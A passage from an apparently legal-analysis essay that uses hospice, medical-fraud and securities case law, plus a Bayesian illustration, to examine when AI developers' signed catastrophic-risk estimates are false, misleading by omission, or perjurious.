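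The best argument for this rule is that Congress chose to rely on doctors' judgment. Medicare's administrators acknowledged that predicting life expectancy "is not an exact science", and removed the word "criteria" from a draft regulation to avoid implying that it set fixed benchmarks. If payment depends on an honest and informed judgment, a second doctor's different judgment doesn't contradict the certification. A government witness, a nurse who had run a Medicare contractor's claim reviews, conceded that two doctors could reach different prognoses without either being right or wrong.

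The government objected that careless hospices would escape liability as long as their doctors' conclusions were defensible afterwards. Carnes replied, "That may well be," and left the problem to Congress and the Medicare agency. But the appeals court sent the case against AseraCare back so that the trial judge could consider evidence she had set aside. Nine former employees had described a practice of keeping relevant information from the doctors who signed. One of them, a former clinical director in Decatur, Alabama, said she usually just handed the doctor a stack of papers. This suggests that some doctors had formed no judgment to certify, though it doesn't show whether any particular patient was dying. An AI company would have the same problem if its chief technology officer signed on the morning of a release without opening the test reports.

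### The argument that a wrong estimate is a false one

Six months later the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected the Eleventh Circuit's approach in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (Greenaway, 2020). Four former employees had sued a New Jersey hospice company. Their expert reviewed the records of 47 patients and concluded that the documents did not support 35 percent of the certification periods. The company's expert answered that a reasonable doctor could have certified every one. The trial judge treated this as only a difference of opinion between experts and ruled for the company.

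Judge Joseph Greenaway objected that the trial judge had merged falsity and scienter, which a plaintiff must prove separately. If proving falsity requires proof of a knowing lie, the scienter requirement is redundant. On his reading, a claim is false if it doesn't meet the government's conditions for payment. One condition is that the records support the prognosis, which a jury can decide after hearing both experts. Doctors who make honest mistakes are still protected, because they lack scienter.

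The evidence in the two cases also differed. Unlike Liao, the expert in the New Jersey case testified that any reasonable doctor would have agreed with him, so his testimony might have been enough for Carnes too. But Greenaway didn't rely on that claim, and held that a difference of medical opinion is enough to send the question of falsity to a jury.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, sided with him later that month in *Jane Winter v. Gardens Regional Hospital* (Bennett, 2020). Winter, a nurse who reviewed admissions at a Los Angeles-area hospital, alleged that the hospital had begun admitting patients unnecessarily after a nursing-home company took a stake in the firm that managed it. In August 2014, she said, the hospital admitted 83.5 percent of the patients who arrived from that company's homes. She listed 65 admissions, some for illnesses that laboratory tests had ruled out.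 The trial judge dismissed her case on the ground that nobody can prove a medical opinion objectively false.

Judge Mark Bennett answered that Congress wrote "false or fraudulent" into the act and did not add "objectively", so judges have no authority to add it. He wrote that a "scientifically untrue" statement is false even if the speaker escapes liability because he didn't know it was untrue. On that definition, an officer's assurance about an AI model would be false whenever the risk really was unreasonable, and the remaining dispute would be about what she knew.

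Bennett also denied that he was contradicting *AseraCare*. Hospice law defers to the doctor's judgment about life expectancy, while Medicare's rules on hospital admission give a doctor's certification "no presumptive weight". The distinction is fair, and it suggests that lawmakers can partly decide what counts as false. If a statute requires an officer to certify "my considered judgment is that the risk is acceptable", courts would probably follow the Eleventh Circuit's approach, but they might not if it requires her to certify "the risk is acceptable".

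The Tenth Circuit had already gone further in 2018, in an opinion reprinted in the *Appendix* (2019) to Intermountain Healthcare's Supreme Court petition. Dr. Gerald Polukoff accused a colleague in Salt Lake City, Dr. Sherman Sorensen, of performing thousands of unnecessary operations to close small holes in the heart. Sorensen's billing records showed 861 closures in 2010, while the Cleveland Clinic reported 37. The leading medical guidelines at first suggested considering the operation only for patients with repeated unexplained strokes, and later made no recommendation. Sorensen's notes show that he understood this standard and rejected it because he considered it "unethical" to wait for another stroke.

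Sorensen may therefore have sincerely believed that his patients needed the surgery. The Tenth Circuit held that a certification that a procedure is "reasonable and necessary" is false if the procedure did not meet "the government's definition of the phrase". A doctor who disagrees with Medicare's definition can argue for a better one, but he can't use his own when he signs Medicare's form. Polukoff also alleged plain dishonesty, including that Sorensen had punctured healthy hearts to create the holes he then closed. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, so it made no finding on any of this.

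Mintz (2018), a law firm, criticized the Tenth Circuit's standard as vague. The criticism is stronger for AI than for medicine, because Medicare's manual defines a "reasonable and necessary" service as one that is safe, effective, not experimental and appropriate, but nobody has written an equivalent for "unreasonable risk". The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk would supply a definition, but a court would have to estimate the risk itself to apply it.

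### When the disputed judgment is a measurement

The Sixth Circuit's 2018 decision in *United States v. Paulus* concerned a judgment about a condition that already existed, the narrowing of patients' arteries. Dr. Paulus, a Kentucky cardiologist, measured the narrowing by reading X-ray images called angiograms. A blockage of at least 70 percent justified inserting a stent, a mesh tube that props the artery open. Prosecutors accused him of recording severe blockages when he had seen mild ones. One of their experts reviewed 62 angiograms that Paulus had scored at 70 percent or more and found no blockage above 40 percent.

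Paulus replied that cardiologists often disagree about the same image. The prosecution's experts accepted that two readings might normally differ by 10 to 20 percentage points, and some published studies had found much larger gaps. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that a reading was an opinion that nobody could confirm or contradict.

The Sixth Circuit reinstated it. An artery is blocked to some degree whether or not doctors can measure it well, so a doctor who sees a 30 percent blockage and records 80 percent has lied. Imprecise measurement makes the lie harder to prove, but the statement can still be false.

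Many claims in an AI safety report resemble Paulus's readings. Graders may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, but an officer who watched the model succeed and reported that it failed has misstated a fact. An estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe is different, because no one can check it by direct observation, as they could check Paulus's readings by looking at the artery.

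In 2020, the same court vacated the conviction. According to Justia's *United States v. Paulus* (2020), a summary of the ruling, consultants for Paulus's hospital had reviewed 1,049 of his procedures and flagged 75 as unnecessary. Paulus knew about the 75, but not about the other 974. A list of 75 bad cases looks like a scheme, but 75 out of 1,049 is an error rate of 7 percent, which could be carelessness or ordinary disagreement. The government's own consultants had flagged 146 of 496, or 29 percent. Anyone who accuses an AI company of ignoring alarming test results should likewise find out how many tests it ran.

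### Where the courts stand in 2026

The appeals courts disagree less than their language suggests. In *When Can Opinions be “False” and Result in False Claims Act Liability*, Salcido (2020) notes that the three that ruled in 2019 and 2020 all look to the common law to decide when an opinion is false. All three would treat a doctor's certification as false if he didn't believe it himself. They disagree about a sincere and informed estimate that another expert considers wrong. In the Eleventh Circuit, the other expert's disagreement alone can't establish falsity. In the Third Circuit, a jury can decide which expert is right, and the defendant has to rely on the other requirements for liability, above all scienter.

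The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Third Circuit's decision, as Troutman's *A Difference of Opinion Remains* (2021) reported. *AseraCare* "remains the leading defense-friendly precedent", according to Mondaq's *Medical Necessity Under the FCA*, and businesses are still trying to extend it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief U.S. ex rel. Behnke v. CVS Caremark* urged the Third Circuit itself to require an objective falsehood. A 2026 review of the act by the law firm Hogan Lovells finds courts still divided about falsity even after *SuperValu*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about what a defendant must know. The firm thinks the Court is increasingly likely to decide whether a reasonable but incorrect interpretation counts as a false statement. That question is about interpreting rules, so the answer might not settle how courts treat forecasts.

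The Eleventh Circuit's approach seems to fit AI forecasts better. Greenaway could define "false" broadly because the False Claims Act has a separate scienter requirement that protects honest people. If a court borrowed his definition for California's SB 53, which doesn't mention scienter, the good-faith exception would have to protect every developer whose honest estimate a jury found less convincing than a rival's. The broad definition is more attractive if a statute sets a numerical limit or prescribes a method that a court can check.

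### How courts treat a bank's estimate of its losses

Company officers sign uncertain estimates in their financial statements too. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much of its lending won't be repaid and set aside a reserve to cover it. In *Fait v. Regions Financial Corp.* (2011), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered a case in which such an estimate looked much too low. Investors had bought securities from Regions, an Alabama bank, in 2008. In early 2009 the bank announced a quarterly loss of more than $5 billion. The investors sued under Section 11, arguing that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans and had overstated the value of another bank it had bought.

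The Second Circuit held that both figures were opinions, because they depended on management's judgment about matters with no objective answer at the time. The investors therefore had to allege both that the estimates were objectively false and that the bank hadn't believed them. They lost because they hadn't alleged disbelief. After *Omnicare*, investors could also base a claim on omitted facts.

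A bank has far better evidence for its estimate of loan losses than an AI developer has for a catastrophe estimate. It makes thousands of loans, sees some of them fail every year, and can compare its record with other banks'. If a loan-loss reserve is an opinion, an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe surely is too. Bank regulators can press a bank to raise its reserves when they think its estimate is too low, even if the bank hasn't lied. A regulator who doubts a developer's risk estimate could use a similar power, which would be quicker than proving the estimate false.

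### What one catastrophe would prove

Under *Fait*, investors must show that an estimate was both wrong and insincere. For a rare event, the obvious evidence is whether the event happens. Probability theory can show how strong that evidence is.

Take the officer who signs for 1 in 10,000 a year and the rival who says 1 in 100. Suppose that an impartial observer, before anything happens, thinks the officer's figure is much more likely to be right and gives odds of 1 to 20 on the rival's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new odds:

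new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the rival is right ÷ chance of the event if the officer is right)

If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.0001, or 100. Multiplying the rival's odds of 1 to 20 by 100 gives 100 to 20, or 5 to 1 in the rival's favor.

If the year passes without a catastrophe, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.99. Ten such years multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9.

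| What the observer sees | Odds multiplied by | Odds on the rival's figure | Probability that the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 10 quiet years | 0.905 | 1 to 22 | 4.3% |
| 70 quiet years | 0.50 | 1 to 40 | 2.4% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 100 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

A developer that points to ten years without a catastrophe has therefore given almost no evidence about which figure is right. It would take about 460 such years to offset the evidence from a single catastrophe.

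The 83 percent depends on the starting odds. If the observer had good reason to start with odds of only 1 to 10,000 for the rival's figure, a catastrophe would raise them to 1 to 100, and the officer's estimate would still be more likely to be correct. The calculation also considers only two possible answers. If a third expert had said 1 in 1,000, a catastrophe would multiply the odds of that estimate against the officer's by ten. A company can also cause a catastrophe, and look terrible in court, even though its officer's estimate was correct. If 20 developers each ran a true risk of 1 in 10,000 every year for ten years, independently of one another, there would be about a 2 percent chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe.

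Even in the worst case for the officer, the calculation is evidence about her accuracy, not her honesty. Two officers at companies with identical models might both sign statements putting the risk at 1 in 10,000, though one believes that figure and the other believes the risk is 1 in 100. A catastrophe is equally likely at both companies, because the model's behavior doesn't depend on what an officer privately thinks. An investigator therefore can't use the fact that a catastrophe happened to determine which officer lied.

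Proof of a high risk is only weak evidence that the officer lied, even if, as a prosecutor might argue, officers usually have some idea of how dangerous their models are. Suppose that 30 percent of officers would know the risk and sign anyway if it were 1 in 100, and that none would be lying if it were 1 in 10,000. Before the catastrophe, the chance that this officer lied is 30 percent of the 4.8 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 100, or about 1.4 percent. Afterwards it is 30 percent of 83 percent, or 25 percent. That is a good reason to open an investigation, but it doesn't meet even the civil standard of more likely than not. Even if investigators were certain that the risk had been 1 in 100, the chance that she lied would rise only to 30 percent. To get further, they would need evidence about the officer herself, such as a message in which she calls her sworn estimate a joke.

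### Judging a risk after the disaster

Jurors are unlikely to work through Bayes' rule. They will know that the catastrophe happened, and they may find it hard to imagine how anyone failed to see it coming. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants decided, as if at an administrative hearing, whether a city should pay for an extra precaution against a river flood. A second group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had damaged someone's property. The instructions applied a version of Hand's formula, under which the precaution was necessary only if the chance of a flood in any year exceeded 10 percent. In the first group, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution. In the second, 57 percent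 found the city negligent for not taking it. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been.

Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial materials plus a warning about hindsight, which told participants to think about how events might have turned out differently. The warning made no significant difference, which is discouraging because an instruction from the judge is the obvious remedy.

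Some of the change may have been rational, since a flood is evidence that floods are likely. But the jurors were asked to judge what the city should have concluded from the information it had, which didn't include the flood. The experiment also used a fairly ordinary disaster and imaginary victims. A real jury considering an AI model that had helped kill 50 people would probably find it harder to ignore the outcome, though nobody has tested that.

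Judges partly guard against hindsight by requiring a plaintiff to identify something that the speakers knew, or had in front of them, when they made the statement. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder accused Chase Manhattan Bank's parent company of hiding how risky its loans and investments were. Much of his case was that bad news in the bank's later reports should have appeared in the earlier ones. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the Second Circuit, called this "fraud by hindsight" and upheld the dismissal.

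Later events can still matter under this rule. A catastrophe might lead investigators to a test report that the company had hidden, and the report would be evidence of what the company knew because it predates the disaster. But an accusation based only on the officer's estimate and the casualty figures should fail. The same reasoning should apply when nothing goes wrong. An officer who invented her figure was still dishonest, and ten years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence that she was careful than a catastrophe would be that she was dishonest.

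### What doctors have that AI developers lack

The hospice cases are useful because a prognosis and a catastrophe estimate are both forecasts that someone signs knowing they may be wrong. The main difference is that doctors have base rates, records of how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Thousands of people die every year of the illnesses that hospice doctors see, and each forecast can be checked within months.

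A doctor's forecasts can be tested as a group even when each one is debatable. If a hospice certifies 1,000 patients as having six months or less to live, and 900 are still alive a year later, its doctors are forecasting either badly or dishonestly, though no single survivor would show that. There is no such group of cases for AI catastrophes. Even if all models were alike, which they aren't, it would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000.

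The lack of base rates also weakens the most promising of Carnes's tests, whether any reasonable expert could have reached the same conclusion. Doctors train in similar ways and consult the same guidelines, so a court can identify an opinion that falls outside the profession's range. If respected AI researchers' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, almost any figure a company wants to sign will fall within that range, and the test will protect reckless officers as well as honest ones.

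The comparison with medicine works better for the parts of an estimate than for the total. Suppose the officer reached 1 in 10,000 by multiplying a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to misuse the model in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 10 chance that the model's help then leads to a catastrophe. The first and last figures are guesses, but the company can measure how often skilled testers get past its safeguards. If the officer knew that they succeeded in one attempt out of five, and had no good reason to think real attackers would do far worse, she should not have used 1 in 100. With the measured rate, her calculation gives 1 in 500, twenty times the risk she signed for. A court could then find her estimate false under Carnes's rule without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

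## Third step: look for contrary evidence that was left out

A safety statement can pass the first two steps and still mislead people. Suppose an officer signs a statement that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. She believes the figure and describes her company's tests accurately. But two weeks earlier, the team that tested whether the model could help with biological weapons told her in a memo that the risk was at least ten times higher, and she doesn't mention it. Nothing she signed is untrue, but most readers would feel deceived if they found out.

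The pension funds in *Omnicare* also made this kind of argument, under Section 11's ban on misleading omissions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Omnicare's reply that an opinion tells people only what the speaker thinks, so leaving out a fact could never make an honest opinion misleading.

### What readers assume about an opinion

Justice Kagan thought Omnicare was partly right. Readers who see "we believe" know that the company may be wrong, so the company doesn't mislead them just by leaving out a fact that proves it wrong. But they also expect the company to have done some research and to hold an opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time".

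A court has to work out what a reasonable investor would assume about the company's research and knowledge, then compare that with the research the company did and what it knew. The opinion is misleading if the two conflict and the company left out a material fact that would have revealed the conflict.

Kagan's main example was the sentence "We believe our conduct is lawful." It could mislead investors if:

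- the company had never consulted a lawyer
- its lawyers had advised the opposite
- it knew that the federal government took the opposite view

The company might be sincere in all three cases, but investors expect a legal opinion in a formal filing to rest on more than intuition. Kagan added that, instead of consulting a lawyer, a company might sometimes reasonably rely on advice from regulators or on consistent industry practice.

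A company doesn't have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, leaving out his doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if he turned out to be right. Investors know that people often weigh conflicting evidence to reach an opinion.

A more precise opinion implies more research. Kagan compared an executive who believes she has "1.3 million TVs" in her warehouse with one who believes she has enough to meet demand. Readers would assume that someone had counted the first executive's stock. An officer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 similarly implies that someone calculated it. If she chose the number because it sounded reassuring, she has misled readers about the work behind it, whatever the true risk is. She could avoid this by explaining how rough the figure is.

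An investor has to identify particular facts about what the company did or knew and explain why leaving them out was misleading, which Kagan called "no small task". A general complaint that the company lacked reasonable grounds isn't enough. The funds had one promising allegation, that an attorney had warned Omnicare that one of its contracts carried "a heightened risk" of liability under the anti-kickback laws. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had left this warning out and, if so, whether it mattered, given the attorney's status and expertise, the other legal information Omnicare had, and the warnings it had included in the filing.

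### The common law behind the rule

The idea is older than Section 11. In *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp.* (1884), the seller of an English hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" although the tenant was behind on his rent. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when one side knows the facts much better than the other, its statement of opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion.

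Kagan cited Bowen along with Section 539 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law. Under that section, a person who gives an opinion about facts that the listener doesn't know may imply that he knows of nothing incompatible with the opinion and that he knows enough to justify forming it. A listener is particularly likely to infer this if the speaker has special knowledge of the subject. An AI developer clearly has such knowledge if it has tested a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

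### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority about untrue statements but thought its rule on omissions asked too much of speakers. At common law, he wrote, listeners could usually take "I believe" to mean only that the speaker held the belief, and sometimes also that he knew of no fact incompatible with it. To disprove that second claim, a plaintiff had to show that no reasonable person in the speaker's position could have held the opinion. Listeners could assume that the speaker had a reasonable basis only in special cases, such as when a doctor advised a patient or a jeweler valued a diamond. Scalia found it "strange" to treat a generic sentence about obeying the law as a claim to have done a meaningful legal investigation, since a director might be relying only on experience or industry practice.

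Scalia's better argument was that a client who relies on a lawyer's opinion also relies on the lawyer's judgment about how much research is enough. A lawyer who honestly believes he has done enough, and is wrong, may have committed malpractice, but he hasn't misrepresented anything. Scalia predicted that investors who had lost money would attack the research behind an opinion when they couldn't attack the opinion itself.

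Kagan answered that a company knows far more than investors do about its business, including its legal problems, so investors can fairly expect its opinions to have a basis. She also pointed out that Section 11 does not require an intent to deceive, so Scalia couldn't bring that requirement in from the common law.

Scalia's complaint about treating companies as experts is weak on AI safety, because developers present themselves as experts on their own models. Scalia also accepted that investors could presume expertise on subjects a company is legally required to cover, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk.

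His argument about how much research is enough is stronger for AI than it was in *Omnicare*, because AI researchers disagree about how much testing would justify confidence in a model, while lawyers broadly agree on how to check whether a contract is legal. Suppose an officer honestly thinks that two weeks of testing is plenty, and a court decides that a reasonable reader would have expected two months. Under Kagan's rule, the officer misled people, though she had no way to look up the right answer. A published safety framework reduces this problem. If the framework promises six tests before release, readers will assume that the company ran all six, and a company that ran only four knows it is omitting that fact.

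### The regulator's criticism that Genzyme left out

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Court should not have addressed omissions until the lower courts had considered them in a real case. A year later, the Second Circuit heard a case that tested the rule well, *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi* (2016), usually called *Tongue v. Sanofi*. It concerned a company that gave investors a numerical forecast without telling them that a regulator had criticized the evidence behind it.

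The company was Genzyme, which was developing the multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada. Patients in its trials could tell which drug they were getting, because Lemtrada required far less frequent doses than the standard treatment. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting which drug, because knowing can bias the results. From 2002 on, the FDA repeatedly raised this concern with the drug's owners. In 2007 it said it "may potentially accept" Genzyme's design if the drug had an "extremely large effect". In 2010 it warned that the lack of blinding would cause "serious difficulties in interpreting the results".

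When Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011, it paid shareholders partly in a security that would pay $1 if the FDA approved Lemtrada by March 31, 2014. Genzyme estimated a 90 percent chance of approval by that date and didn't mention the FDA's criticism. The FDA published its concerns in November 2013, and the price of the security fell from $2.00 to $0.77. The agency rejected the drug the next month. It approved Lemtrada in November 2014, too late for the payment.

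The investors sued and lost. Judge Barrington Parker saw no serious conflict between the forecast and the criticism, because the FDA had left approval possible if the drug's effect was large enough, which it was. He also thought buyers of such a complicated security would know that drug companies and the FDA constantly argue about trial design. The FDA had publicly recommended double-blind trials, and Genzyme had disclosed that its own trials were not double-blind. Parker accepted that the investors would have liked to know about the criticism and might have acted differently if they had. But in his view, *Omnicare* did not entitle them to everything they might want for their own forecast.

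The Second Circuit was arguably too generous to Genzyme. The company gave its 90 percent figure in March 2011, before the final trials had produced results, so it couldn't yet know whether the effect would be large enough. "May potentially accept" is also much weaker than a promise. But the investors' lawyers conceded they had never alleged that the FDA's criticism was unusual for a new drug.

Parker remarked that a layperson might have taken Genzyme's optimism as an assurance of success. That could matter for AI, because SB 53 covers statements made to anyone, including people who don't know how developers and their evaluators usually argue. If a court assumes the reasonable reader is an ordinary citizen, a developer may have to disclose more than Genzyme did.

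### Applying the test outside registration statements

Section 11 doesn't cover most of what a public company tells investors, such as remarks on a conference call. Investors who think such remarks misled them usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule describes misleading omissions in almost the same words as Section 11, but the investor also has to prove scienter.

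Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016) explains why the omissions test is hard to combine with a fraud rule. The test can make a speaker liable for an honest opinion, while a fraud rule is supposed to catch people who meant to deceive or were at least reckless. In 2015, a federal court in Louisiana considered claims against executives who had called their oil company's liquidity "strong" before it went bankrupt. The court doubted that *Omnicare* directly applied to a fraud claim, but used it as guidance. Most courts had applied *Omnicare* without discussing the problem.

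The Ninth Circuit also applied all three of *Omnicare*'s standards, including the one for omissions, to Rule 10b-5, according to Justia's summary, *City of Dearborn Heights Act 345 Police & Fire Retirement System* (2017). In that case, a pension fund claimed that Align Technology, a maker of clear dental aligners, had misled investors about a subsidiary's goodwill, the part of its value that buyers can't trace to particular assets. The fund lost because it had not adequately alleged that Align's statements were false.

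Bloomberg Law suggests asking separately whether the omission made the opinion misleading and whether the speaker acted with scienter. It predicts that very few sincere opinions would be both misleading and made with scienter. The officer who left out her team's memo might be an exception, because she had read it. If her staff had never shown it to her, she would probably have misled investors without committing fraud.

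*Omnicare* doesn't bind a court applying SB 53, but Kagan's reasoning about omissions fits the California law better than her reasoning about untrue statements. She applied Section 11's omissions clause to opinions because that clause refers simply to "statements", as SB 53 does.

### Silence and half-truths

A company can try to avoid telling half-truths by staying silent. Investors challenged this tactic in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Macquarie owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulfur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its stock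 fell about 41 percent. Investors argued that an SEC regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat, so its silence alone violated Rule 10b-5.

The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing on a subject and its silence has no special meaning. In her example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers leaving a legally required fact out of a registration statement. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

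Under this decision, an AI company that publishes no test results hasn't violated Rule 10b-5, however bad the results were. If it publishes four good results as its evidence of safety and leaves out two bad ones, it has told investors a half-truth, which can violate the rule.

That gives companies a reason to say less, but the reporting duties in the state AI laws partly counteract it, because an attorney general can act on a missing summary without showing that anyone was misled. In criminal law, some false-statement laws don't cover half-truths, as the Supreme Court held about one of them in *Thompson v. United States* (2025).

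### What warnings can fix

A company can keep an opinion from misleading people by disclosing its basis or making clear how tentative it is. In a 2015 summary of *Omnicare*, the law firm Proskauer advised companies that say they believe they are complying with the law to mention any lawsuits and conflicting court decisions on the subject, and to warn that regulators might disagree. The officer in the opening example could disclose her team's view by writing, "We put the risk at 1 in 10,000, although our biological testing team considers it at least ten times higher."

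Scalia asked whether companies would have to write "In my highly tentative estimation" to satisfy the majority, since "in my estimation" is already a hedge. But adding adjectives is unlikely to help much. If the problem is a missing fact, the surest remedy is to include it. Readers can't learn from the warning "AI is unpredictable and our tests may miss some dangers" that a test found a danger. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, the company already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so.

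Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbor blocks private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement, such as a projection or a plan, if the company labeled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also blocks the suit if the investor can't prove the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The trial judge in the Sanofi case also relied on this protection, because the company had included warnings and hadn't known its forecasts were false.

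The safe harbor covers claims about the future, so it might protect "we expect our next model to stay below the threshold" but not "this model stayed below the threshold". It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic therefore can't use it to defend the forecasts in the registration statement for its November 2026 offering. It could still argue that its warnings kept those forecasts from being misleading, since *Omnicare* requires courts to read an opinion together with the text around it. Once a company is public, forecasts in its annual reports and investor calls can qualify. None of this applies to SB 53, which has its own good-faith exception.

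### Four questions for a safety statement

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We believe this model poses no unreasonable risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon." Someone checking it for misleading omissions could ask:

1. **Did the company do the research that a reader would assume?** Most readers would assume that it tested the model it released. If it tested an earlier version and then trained the model further, it should mention that. It should also explain anything that limited the tests, which the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio failed to do when it described its reactor inspections to regulators.
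2. **Who disagreed?** Expertise matters more than the number of people. Kagan's junior lawyer was outnumbered by six senior colleagues who knew the subject. If the only person who objects is the head of biological testing, and the six who approve are product managers, the objection is closer to a lawyer's contrary advice. It matters less if the company answered her with new tests that addressed her concern.
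3. **Did an outside evaluator object?** After the Sanofi case, a developer can probably leave out routine criticism, especially if the evaluator explained what would resolve it and the developer did that. It would be much riskier to leave out a flat recommendation against release. An evaluator can also accept a conclusion while criticizing the evidence for it, as the evaluation group METR did in its 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. A company that quotes only the agreement has told a half-truth.
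4. **Did the company leave out bad results, and could readers tell?** A developer that writes "we ran a range of tests, including these four" has at least told readers that there were others. "We ran these four tests" is simply false if it ran six.

### When the missing result is behind a redaction

Readers can see a redaction, which makes it different from an ordinary omission. Someone who finds a black bar labeled "details of two biological tests removed to protect public safety" knows she hasn't seen everything, and can trust the developer's opinion a little less. Under *Omnicare*, a court would have to consider the label as part of the surrounding text, so the label would probably give the developer some protection.

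How much protection the label gives is uncertain, because it doesn't show whether the hidden results were good or bad. The reader will probably assume that the company removed dangerous details, such as the name of a pathogen. If it instead removed the fact that the model failed a test, its opinion that the risk is acceptable could still mislead her. The company could have written that "the model exceeded our threshold on one of six tests" without giving an attacker anything useful, so it would be hard to justify hiding that sentence for public safety.

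The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer that redacts its transparency report to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The same opinion might then mislead the public but not the regulator, who could see the failed test.

The bill also limits redactions in the reports that independent verifiers write about very large developers. The developer publishes those reports and may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. If the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, they can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the bill allows the redaction, and may read the hidden text privately. Members of the public can't request a review, or use the Freedom of Information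 Act to get the Under Secretary's copy of the report, because the bill exempts that copy from the Act.

### The verifier's stricter promise

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would certify that its report omits nothing material, which comes close to a general disclosure requirement. *Omnicare* requires less of companies, because leaving out a material fact matters only if it makes something in the document misleading. Kagan stressed that the omissions clause in Section 11 "is not a general disclosure requirement".

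The difference could have changed the outcome for Genzyme. The company was allowed to leave out the FDA's criticism because its forecast wasn't misleading without it. A verifier who had certified the same filing in the bill's words could not have used that defense. The only question would have been whether the criticism was material, and the trial judge doubted the materiality of at least some of it.

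The bill doesn't define "material". In securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. But the Under Secretary would be reading a verifier's report for a different reason, and might want to know about a junior engineer's doubts that investors would ignore. A cautious verifier would therefore have a reason to include every dissent, which could make the important ones harder to find.

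A verifier that honestly overlooked a failed test would not violate the bill's separate ban on knowing omissions, although its certification would be wrong. If the developer had withheld the test records, the verifier would have to describe that limit on its access in the report.

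## What changes when the statement is sworn

The officer who left out her team's memo has so far had to worry about lawsuits from investors or an attorney general. If she had signed the same statement under penalty of perjury, a prosecutor could also try to send her to prison. The prosecutor would probably lose, because perjury law covers lies but mostly not half-truths. However, a California provision, read literally, would make almost any confident sworn statement about catastrophic risk a crime.

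### The offences

Under the general federal perjury statute, Section 1621 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, someone who has taken an oath commits perjury by wilfully stating a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". The officer doesn't have to swear in person, because Section 1746 of Title 28 lets people replace most oaths with a signed, dated declaration that the contents are true under penalty of perjury. A wilful lie in that declaration is also perjury. A sworn AI attestation to a federal agency would almost certainly take this form.

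Section 1623 creates a separate offence for false declarations in federal court and grand jury proceedings. It would matter only if the officer repeated her claims there.

At the federal level, an oath adds less than the debate over SB 1047 might suggest, because Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, sworn or not, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years, the same as for perjury. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer's employee who deliberately lied in a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce could go to prison under Section 1001, even though the bill doesn't require anyone to swear to the report.

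California Penal Code section 118 covers both statements under oath and statements under penalty of perjury. It would have applied to anyone who lied in the certifications that the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required. Perjury carries a sentence of two, three or four years in state prison, according to the California Code.

| Offence | Statements covered | State of mind | Usual maximum prison term |
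|---|---|---|---|
| Federal perjury (Section 1621) | Sworn statements that federal law authorizes | Wilful; the speaker does not believe the statement | 5 years |
| False declarations (Section 1623) | Sworn statements in federal court or grand jury proceedings | Knowing | 5 years |
| False statements (Section 1001) | Statements in federal matters, sworn or not | Knowing and wilful | 5 years |
| California perjury (Section 118) | Sworn statements that California law authorizes | Wilful; the speaker knows the statement is false | 4 years |

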